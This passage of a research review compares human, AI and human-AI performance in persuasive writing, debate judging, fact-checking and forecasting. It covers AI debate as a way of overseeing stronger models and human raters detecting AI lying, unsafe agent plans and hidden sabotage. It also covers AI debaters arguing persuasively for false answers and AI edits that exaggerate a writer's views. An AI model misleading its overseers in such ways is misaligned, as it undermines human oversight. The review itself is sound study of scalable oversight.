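In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinion by 1.41 points more than the paragraphs people wrote alone. This result shows augmentation, but it can't establish synergy because Röttger and colleagues don't report a separate comparison with unedited AI text. With so few edits, the assisted and unedited texts would probably have performed about the same.

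The gain also depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impression of the writer. On average, AI assistance made writers seem more confident, better informed and more extreme. The assisted text had an advantage of 2.87 points where the AI changed this impression a lot, but no significant advantage where it changed it little. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion makes the text more persuasive. The weakness of the original paragraphs could also explain the result, because the AI changed the impression most when the person's own paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph is easy to beat. In either case, the person may win more agreement with an opinion that differs somewhat from their own.

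Warnings about distortion didn't change how often people edited. When Röttger and colleagues instead selected AI drafts that stayed closer to the writer's position, the exaggeration of that position fell by about half, but people preferred the AI version only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the selection.

### Human editors in the GPT-3 period and after

The closest thing to a three-arm test of persuasion is several years old. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real propaganda articles with articles by GPT-3, a model that predates ChatGPT, and tested whether human help made GPT-3's articles more persuasive. In one condition, a person read 18 GPT-3 articles and discarded the two that failed to make the intended point. Agreement with the propaganda's claims rose to 45.6%, which was no longer significantly different from agreement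 among readers of the original articles.

Human selection clearly made GPT-3's articles more persuasive, but only about as persuasive as the human-written propaganda, so this condition does not demonstrate synergy. The researchers also had a person edit GPT-3's instructions, and report that some combinations of editing and selection were at least as persuasive as the originals. A higher average would count as synergy only if the difference were significant. Selection also helped partly because GPT-3 sometimes missed the point of the assignment, which current models rarely do with one this simple.

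Liu and colleagues report that people in a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues rated GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages as more effective than messages from a public health authority. Such ratings are weaker evidence of persuasion than a measured change of opinion.

*Generative propaganda* examines a real state-backed propaganda website before and after it adopted AI tools, which increased the number and range of its articles. To test whether the tools also changed the site's persuasiveness, the researchers showed Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* reports that the sample was 880 adults and that persuasion and credibility did not differ significantly. AI helped this operation by letting it publish more articles of about the same quality. Comparing single articles doesn't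 measure that benefit, just as comparing single messages wouldn't measure much of the AI's lead in conversation.

### Teams in competitive debate

Competitive debating seems a natural place to divide work between a person and an AI, because research, writing and live rebuttal are separate jobs. There is some evidence that people and AI have different strengths. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared 30 evidence cards by American college debaters with cards that a version of GPT-4 made from the same sources. An evidence card is a quotation from a source with a short summary and marked passages to read aloud.

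Cause-and-effect reasoning appeared in 97% of the students' cards and 37% of GPT-4's, while factual knowledge appeared in 20% of the students' cards and 47% of GPT-4's. A team could try to combine these strengths by having the AI collect facts and the student build the argument, but nobody tested a combined card. The sample was also small, and GPT-4 had less room to show its reasoning because the passages it chose for reading aloud averaged 24 words, compared with 67 for the students.

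*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system that could support such a team. DeepDebater competes in American policy debate, a format with eight speeches and heavy use of evidence cards. Groups of AI agents search a database of more than three million cards, draft parts of the case and criticise each other's drafts. In hybrid mode, a person can intervene at any stage or give any of the speeches as the AI's teammate.

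Roush and colleagues did not test the hybrid mode. Their experiments covered only the AI's own work:

- Five experienced coaches rated three of the system's arguments and three written by people, without knowing which was which. The system's arguments scored 4.32 out of 5 for quality, against 3.65 for the human ones.
- In 20 simulated debates against human-written cases, an AI judge gave the system 85% of the wins. Two other AI judges gave it 80% and 83%. (The last figure can't come from 20 single decisions, which would give a multiple of 5%.)

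The coaches' ratings are the better evidence, although they cover only six arguments. In the simulated debates, the human side was a case written in advance that nobody could adapt during the debate, and AI judges may favour text that resembles their own. Neither experiment shows whether a person would improve the system or slow it down.

DeepDebater's hybrid mode makes it practical to run the missing comparison of human-AI teams with humans alone and AI alone. The same debaters could compete with and without the system, and the system could also compete by itself. All three would face the same opponents, and the human judges wouldn't know which was which. Equal speaking time would limit how much the AI could gain by saying more, so a person's choice of arguments would be more likely to affect the result.

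## Experiments with people and AI systems as judges of debates

The contests described so far tested persuasion, but when a person judges a debate between AI systems, the test is whether the person chooses the right answer. In most of these experiments, people judged more accurately after reading a debate than before, which is augmentation. None of the experiments showed synergy. In the newest one, several AI models answering alone scored far above people who had read a debate.

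### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with hard questions about long texts. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried one-turn and two-turn debates, with people as both debaters and judges. According to Kenton and colleagues, these debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported an experiment in which skilled human debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

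A year later, Khan and colleagues got debates between AI systems to work. They used science fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. A whole debate came to at most 900 words. The judge then chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one:

| | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
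|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 21 human judges had passed a training and selection phase, so they were probably more careful than most people. They also had a good sense of when they were right, as they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of cases and 94% of those answers were correct. They were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Most of their mistakes came in debates where the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations.

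The quotations mattered a great deal because a tool checked them against the story. AI judges became less accurate when debaters could only argue and more accurate when they could only quote. Without checked quotations, a debater can invent a version of the story that supports the wrong answer, and the judge cannot tell.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether skill at arguing helps true claims more than false ones. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues later found that stronger debaters also improved accuracy on other tasks, but by less.

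### Why these experiments don't test synergy

The rise from 60% to 88% is a large augmentation. But GPT-4 Turbo answered 92.5% of questions correctly when it could read the story itself, which is higher than the 88% people reached with a debate. Khan and colleagues included this score as a ceiling for their AI judges, but it also serves as a rough AI-alone comparison.

The human-alone condition is artificial too. The 60% score comes from people choosing between two answers about a story they have never seen, and it is not far above guessing. Khan and colleagues expect people who can read the story to get at least 89% of these questions right. The debate helps people who can't read it mainly by telling them what is in it. This is a reasonable model of oversight where an expert knows things that the supervisor can't look up, but it gives the person nothing to contribute that the AI lacks.

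Khan and colleagues measure how much of the story's value reaches the judge through a debate:

performance gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − accuracy with no help) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy with no help)

The AI judges recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or roughly 60%, of the gap. A judge who did as well with the debate as with the text would recover 100%, so only a higher figure would mean that the debate had beaten an AI that simply read the story and answered.

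A test of synergy would have to start from the AI's own answers and check whether the judge rejects the wrong ones and keeps the right ones. Kenton and colleagues came close to this with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer the model would have given anyway. On hidden-text questions, that answer was right 88% of the time. The judges, who were also AI models and mostly weaker than the debaters, caught far more wrong answers than in open consultancy, where a single adviser argues for its own answer. But they also rejected more right answers, which made them less accurate overall on the hidden-text questions than in open consultancy.

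If an AI answers 88 of 100 questions correctly and a judge rejects one in ten of those correct answers, the judge has to catch nine of the twelve wrong answers to do as well as the AI alone.

### Debaters with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, in which the judge could see everything the debaters could. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Any advantage they had over the judge came from ability and knowledge, which is closer to the situation that oversight researchers worry about.

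The results were mixed. GPT-3.5 did better after reading a debate than when answering directly (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B, the weakest model, was too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn because the debaters were copies of it. Elasky and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, which Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). According to their summary, debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

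Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, so their results apply to people only by analogy. People know less than a current model about most subjects, but they may be better at noticing a weak argument.

### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

A judge who already has an opinion might read a debate only for arguments that support it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking aerosols. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one for "true" and one for "false". Both cited sources, and the judge could question them. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

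| Share of correct judgements | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical judges | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All judges | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics about 7 points more accurate than they were at the start. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate. The gains reported in the abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between final accuracy with debate and with consultancy.

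Of the judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it, only 49% kept it. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debate sessions. Hearing the other side seems to have helped people keep correct answers.

Rahman and colleagues also had AI judges read debates. GPT-4o without further instructions was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. With a persona based on a human participant (including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19), it was right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. The AI judges gave these answers after reading a debate, so the scores don't measure the AI alone. Rahman and colleagues tested claims about climate change with AI judges only, so their findings about people come entirely from claims about COVID-19.

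It isn't clear why a persona should improve accuracy. It didn't make the AI's judgements more like people's, since the AI agreed with the human judges on 66% of claims with a persona and 68% without one. Two judges who are right 70.1% and 78.5% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false questions if their mistakes were unrelated (0.701 × 0.785 + 0.299 × 0.215). So the AI judges with personas and the people mostly made different mistakes.

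### What 507 people learned from debates

Carro and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to having all three arms. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as exascale computing and mirror molecules. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that the government funded research into such flights and concluded they weren't viable.

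Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. The participant then chose between the two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate and answered again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The researchers told participants not to look anything up, and kept the sample roughly balanced between people who started with the right general belief and people who started with the wrong one.

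| Condition | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
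| Debate, confidence-weighted vote of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

In the plain debate condition, 19 of the 92 participants changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4 changed the other way (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Their average confidence nevertheless rose from 57 to 73, the largest increase in any condition with a single judge.

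The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Other groups of individual judges began at about 50%, so this group's starting score of 41.3% may be partly bad luck, and people who are guessing tend to move back towards 50% on a second try. With only 92 people, the final 57.6% is also not clearly above chance.

But two other groups read a debate in the same way before their discussions started. Across all three groups, 58 people changed to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, and accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be chance. The combined gain of about 10 points is a more reliable estimate, and it is close to the 7 points that Rahman and colleagues found.

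In the plain debate condition, accuracy rose the most among people who started with the wrong general belief, from 20% to 44%. Among people who started with the right belief, it rose from 62% to 70%.

When people answered a question about a claim related to the one debated, their accuracy was 58.4%. Carro and colleagues interpret this as evidence that what people learn carries over to related questions, but the result is not significantly above chance, so the evidence is weak.

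### Voting and discussion

After their experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. They didn't run a separate experiment on voting. In the confidence-weighted version, each vote counts in proportion to the person's confidence. If two people choose the first statement with confidences of 30 and 40, and a third chooses the second statement with a confidence of 90, the second statement wins by 90 to 70.

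Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest score of any human condition, 65.3%, but it got only two more groups right than plain majority voting (47 instead of 45). Confidence was somewhat informative, since judgements made after a debate with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

The gain from voting was nearly 20 points, about twice the gain for individuals. Simple probability explains much of the difference. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, a majority is right with probability

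p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than p when p is above one half and lower when p is below it. At 48.5%, the accuracy of individuals before a debate, the formula gives 48%. At 58.6%, their accuracy afterwards, it gives 63%, close to the observed 62.5%. Debate raised individual accuracy from just below one half to above it, and voting magnified the change. By the same formula, when most people remain wrong about a question after a debate, a vote would make the group less accurate than its average member.

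Groups of two to four people were no more accurate after talking for 3 to 10 minutes in a chat room with a neutral coordinator (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In the hybrid condition, one person discussed the question with two AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people out of 105, which could easily be chance. This result is weak evidence of how useful an AI partner can be, because the researchers had given one model the true general belief and the other the false one, so the person was in effect reading a second, shorter debate. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 85% of these questions correctly when nobody told it what to believe, so a person who had just asked it would have done much better.

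### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same task to eight AI models. Without any instruction about what to believe, the models scored as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
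| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The five larger models had little room to improve because they already answered most questions correctly. The three small ones lost accuracy partly because they tended to favor the side that argued first. After a debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the correct side argued first and 27% when it argued second.

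The researchers also wanted AI judges that started out wrong, as many people do, so they instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief. This brought the larger models' accuracy before the debate down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, while that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because a model that kept a wrong answer may just have been staying in its role. The models were told to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

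The panels of AI judges used the same assigned beliefs. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell significantly during discussion, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Almost all of the loss came from panels in which two of the three copies held the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. When consensus was required, judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted the panels that failed to agree, about 4% of the total, as wrong. Forced consensus still did worse than voting, which reached 53.8%, or 55.3% when votes were weighted.

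Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven, whose judges were drawn from five models and given different demographic personas. In panels of seven Claude copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion. The difference between these changes is significant. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so discussion is less likely to correct them. However, the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, and it isn't known which helped. Carro and colleagues also didn't try voting in mixed panels, which might have done as well as discussion with less computation.

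Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference. (Khan and colleagues had found a gain of 4 points from taking the majority of three answers by GPT-4 Turbo after a debate, and no further gain from more.)

### People and AI models side by side

The models answered the same questions as people before the debate, so their scores show how accurate AI is alone. The five larger models scored between 85% and 93%. The best human condition, a confidence-weighted vote after a debate, reached 65.3%, and even the small models scored higher than that before the debate. Debate made people more accurate, but they still did much worse than AI alone. The reviews found the same pattern of augmentation without synergy in other decision tasks.

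The real gap could be larger, because the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, probably knows at least as much as the models that judged the debates. Carro and colleagues don't report how often it would have been right on its own, reasoning that a debater also needs other abilities, such as arguing persuasively for a statement it knows is false.

The size of the gap is less certain, though, because the conditions differed in several ways. The questions are about published facts, which the models had very likely seen in training, while the people had to answer from memory on subjects chosen because they were unfamiliar. The gap therefore reflects knowledge more than judgement, and the models would have less of an advantage on questions that require weighing new evidence. For most practical purposes, a fairer test of people working alone would let them use a search engine, and they might then score well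 above 50%.

The samples also differ. The researchers balanced the human sample so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief, but they did not balance the models in this comparison. Among groups in which most people started with the right belief, the weighted vote reached 86%, about the same as GPT-4o. In practice, nobody could pick out such groups without already knowing the answer. Each person also judged only one question, while each model judged nearly all of the 100 pairs. No outside expert checked the statements, so a few faulty items could lower everyone's score.

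People and AI judges ranked differently in the earlier experiments. People judged debates better than AI models in the experiment by Khan and colleagues (88% and 76%), and about as well as GPT-4o without a persona in the one by Rahman and colleagues. Newer models may explain some of the change, but the judges' prior knowledge probably explains more. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the debates were about a story that neither people nor AI judges could see, so both had to rely on the debate, and both gained 28 percentage points from it. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people gained more from reading a debate than most of the models, but they started 35 to 45 points behind the larger ones.

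None of the experiments asked whether a person could improve on the answers that the AI would have given if nobody had assigned it a side. They support the following claims:

| Study | Arms measured | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Person alone; person with a debate between people | A test of augmentation, which found no significant gain |
| Michael and colleagues | Person with a debate; person with a consultant | Debate between skilled people beats consultancy |
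| Khan and colleagues | Person alone (without the text); person with a debate; AI alone, as a ceiling for AI judges | Augmentation when the text is hidden; no sign of synergy |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI alone; AI judges with a debate; no people | Debate can help a weaker AI judge, mainly when the text is hidden |
| Rahman and colleagues | Person alone; person with a debate; AI judges after a debate | Augmentation, including for people with strong beliefs |
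| Carro and colleagues | Person alone; person with a debate; AI alone, using the judge models and not the debater | Augmentation; evidence against synergy on questions of published fact |

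## Experiments that combine human and AI judgements

In the debates described so far, the AI debaters mostly argued for assigned answers. When an AI and people each give their own answers to the same question, researchers can test directly for synergy by combining the answers and comparing the result with each source alone. People and AI systems get many different questions wrong, so combining their answers could improve accuracy a lot, but researchers have mostly failed to achieve this. The clearest success is a fact-checking experiment.

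### Opportunity, risk and the perfect selector

Suppose a person and an AI have both answered a set of questions, and someone has to choose between their answers each time. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define two quantities that limit what the choice can achieve:

- Opportunity is the share of questions on which the human is right and the AI wrong. Choosing the human's answer to these questions corrects an error.
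- Risk is the share of questions on which the human is wrong and the AI right. Choosing the human's answer to these questions introduces an error.

A perfect selector picks the right answer whenever either party has given it. Its accuracy is

AI accuracy + opportunity = human accuracy + risk

So its gain over the AI equals the opportunity, its gain over the human equals the risk, and its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of these numbers.

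Shi and colleagues recruited 416 online raters and used 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. The human answer to each question is the most common one among three raters, and the AI is a Claude Sonnet model. The two were about equally accurate:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
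| Human wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

A perfect selector would score 78.0%, or 12.7 points more than the AI. If human and AI errors had been unrelated, the gain would have been about 22 points (0.625 × 0.347), so people and the AI tended to get the same questions wrong. But a second AI would have been a worse partner than the humans. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 for humans and a model. A perfect selector choosing between the two models would have scored 74.9% on the test questions, compared with at least 78.1% for one choosing between humans and either model.

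The ceiling is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and lay raters on 952 questions about science, long documents, factual claims and deception. The AI scored 68.9% and the humans, by majority vote, 49.9%. The humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions (the opportunity), so a perfect selector would score 77.8%, almost the same as in the first study. These scores imply that the AI was right and the humans wrong on about 28% (the risk). When only one party was right, it was the humans in only about a quarter of cases, compared with 45% in the study by Shi and colleagues. Siding with the humans on all of these questions would lose about three right answers for each error corrected.

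### Selecting answers by confidence

In practice, the correct answer isn't known when choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, so selection rules usually rely on confidence. The simplest rule uses the human's answer when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold.

For this to work, the AI has to be less confident when it is wrong. This differs from calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. Suppose an AI answers 65 of 100 questions correctly and reports 65% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which 35 answers are wrong. An AI that reports 99% confidence in its right answers and 90% in its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 95% would identify every error.

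AUROC is a common measure of how well confidence scores separate right from wrong answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so it is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Shi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's reported confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. They also rescaled the scores to improve calibration, which makes it fairer to compare a human's confidence with an AI's. Rescaling can't do much to improve AUROC, though, because it largely preserves the order of the scores.

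These signals were too weak. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations, which varied the dataset, the confidence score, the rescaling, and which AI and which human answers they combined. For each one they took the selection rule that did best on the test questions. The results still averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Choosing the best rule after seeing the test results should flatter it, so a rule chosen in advance would probably do worse. (The standard is also strict, since nobody knows in advance whether the humans or the AI will do better on a new kind of question.)

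Classifiers trained on the internal activity of a small open model to predict its errors didn't produce consistent gains either, nor did a rule that used the content of the question. That rule caught more of the AI's errors than one based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also overruled more of the AI's right answers.

The best rules that Xu and colleagues tried scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points above the AI. That is about four questions out of 952, and they estimated that their study had a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. The rules they tried kept the AI's answer 93% to 99% of the time.

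Confidence was least useful on questions about deception, where its AUROC was about 0.5. Yet human and AI errors differed most on these questions. In one dataset, people noticed social manipulation while the AI detected technical threats. In another, people recognised ordinary fraud and the AI detected sabotage hidden in routine operations. A rule that could tell the cases suited to people from those suited to the AI might do much better than one based on confidence.

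### Why selection worked in fact-checking

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used the same threshold rule and did beat both the human raters and the AI alone. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched that answer. When its confidence was 0.62 or less, the human raters' majority vote was used instead.

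| | Sentences | AI | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| AI confidence 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The first row follows from the other two.) Using the humans' answers for the 280 uncertain sentences added about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, significantly above the AI's 87.7%.

The rule worked because people were more accurate than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on those sentences than on the ones where it was confident, while the humans' accuracy was only 11 points lower. Xu and colleagues found that people were less accurate than the AI even where it was unsure. On the 122 test questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it scored 37.7% and unaided people scored 28.4%.

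The tasks probably explain much of this difference. A careful person with a search engine can check most factual sentences, even ones that are hard for an AI. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions required specialist knowledge. Lay raters got only 12.5% right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and experts might have produced a crossover.

The two studies also measured confidence and tested their thresholds differently. Jain and colleagues had up to 50 verdicts per sentence from an AI built for one task. Shi and colleagues relied on reported confidence or five sampled answers. They applied each threshold to several kinds of question, including two datasets they had not used to set it. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than it would on new sentences. But other thresholds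 also beat the AI, so this can't easily explain the whole result.

Even Xu and colleagues found some synergy on their low-confidence questions. When they combined the AI's answers with those of individual raters, the combination was significantly more accurate than either alone. The difference was not significant when they used the raters' majority votes instead.

### Averaging two forecasts

Researchers can also average two judgements instead of choosing between them. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* with forecasts of how much 30 technology projects would raise on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The AI models, 346 managers and three investors with business-school training all worked from the same 500-word summaries. They made their predictions while fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the outcome in training.

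Csaszar and colleagues scored each forecast by its rank correlation with the actual order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for a random one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, the best investor 0.45 and the managers' pooled ranking 0.19. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, which was less accurate than Gemini's ranking alone.

A standard formula shows when this happens. If two forecasts have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome and r₁₂ with each other, their equally weighted average has a correlation of

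(r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + r₁₂))

The formula is exact for forecasts on a standardised scale and approximate for rankings. With r₁ = 0.74 and r₂ = 0.45, the average beats the AI only if r₁₂ is below about 0.29. Csaszar and colleagues report correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.58 between the investors and the top models. At 0.58, the formula gives 0.67 for the average, which matches the result they observed. Even the best possible weighting would then have barely improved on the AI alone, because nearly everything the investor knew was already in the AI's forecast.

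Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap". Nobody in their experiment worked with an AI, because the researchers merged finished human and AI rankings by a formula. They say that people who interact with an AI while forecasting might still improve on the AI's forecasts. Tech Times (2026) nevertheless described the combined forecasts as human-in-the-loop teams and quoted Csaszar as saying, "If you include a human in the mix, performance decreases."

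The comparison also uses hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand that Gemini would be the best of about 20 models. In a second round with 26 other projects, the models' rankings correlated only moderately with their earlier rankings (0.54), so someone who had to pick a model in advance might have gained more from averaging. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini raised the score from 0.74 to 0.77, but the gain was not significant.

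The managers also did much better when judged by how much money their top five picks raised, which is closer to what an investor wants. Those picks raised 85% as much as the actual top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. The managers were poor at ranking the mediocre projects but good at spotting the few that raised a lot.

### When help makes people repeat the AI's errors

AI assistance can cause over-reliance, where people follow the AI when it is wrong and would have done better without it. The opposite problem is under-reliance, where people reject help that is right.

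In one method that Shi and colleagues tested, Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without its confidence. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions that Sonnet got right.

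This lowers the maximum accuracy that any later selection could reach. Multiplying the AI's 34.7% error rate by 20.6% gives an opportunity of 7.1%, down from 12.7%, so a perfect selector would now score 72.4% instead of 78.0%. Measuring only the assisted humans' accuracy would have missed almost all of this loss.

In a second method, Gemini split each task into parts and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the tasks Gemini got wrong still fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work. Raters with help also missed more of the detailed unsafe plans by AI agents. They recognised 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help, compared with 89.7% unaided.

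Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. The assistants also sometimes gave worse advice than the AI whose errors the researchers counted. On one set of factual questions, the assistants lacked the web search that the AI had used when answering alone, and accuracy with Sonnet's suggestions fell by 26.3 points. Still, people had trouble recognising good advice. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about emotional conversations.

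Jain and colleagues tested whether the kind of help matters by showing separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output on the 280 uncertain sentences. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so there was no sign of over-reliance. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong.

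People can check and interpret a quotation themselves, even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, whereas a verdict lets them skip that work. Evidence was also the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. In a further round, majority votes by people who were shown evidence were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

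One group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This amounts to a one-turn debate. It didn't cause over-reliance, but the group was no more accurate than unaided raters and did significantly worse than raters shown only the evidence. A debate with rebuttals might have been more useful.

The benefit of evidence also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the full output with a verdict and confidence score made raters less accurate. Someone running such a system would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still improves accuracy.

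Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the help didn't make people less accurate even where the AI was wrong, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy that Shi and colleagues found. Overall, human accuracy rose to 38.3% with help, mainly because people adopted the AI's correct suggestions. This was barely above the AI's own accuracy of 37.7%.

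Splitting up the task also failed on Xu and colleagues' deception questions because the AI's subquestions didn't address whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously, which the raters had to decide. For example, the AI divided a conversation about gardening into questions about the gardening advice.

### Questioning the AI and checking its claims

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do better if they can question the AI, and if they can research its claims themselves. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, which could lead them to look for reasons to accept its answers.

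In the first study, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban (a constructed language), then discussed them with GPT-3.5. They were 55% accurate alone and 71% accurate after the conversation, while the AI alone scored 75%. Working with the AI therefore improved on human performance (augmentation) but did not beat the AI alone (synergy).

Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who only had the conversation, but the difference was not significant. Reading the arguments did make them more accurate on questions that the AI got wrong. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that reading both sides made people less inclined to accept a wrong answer.

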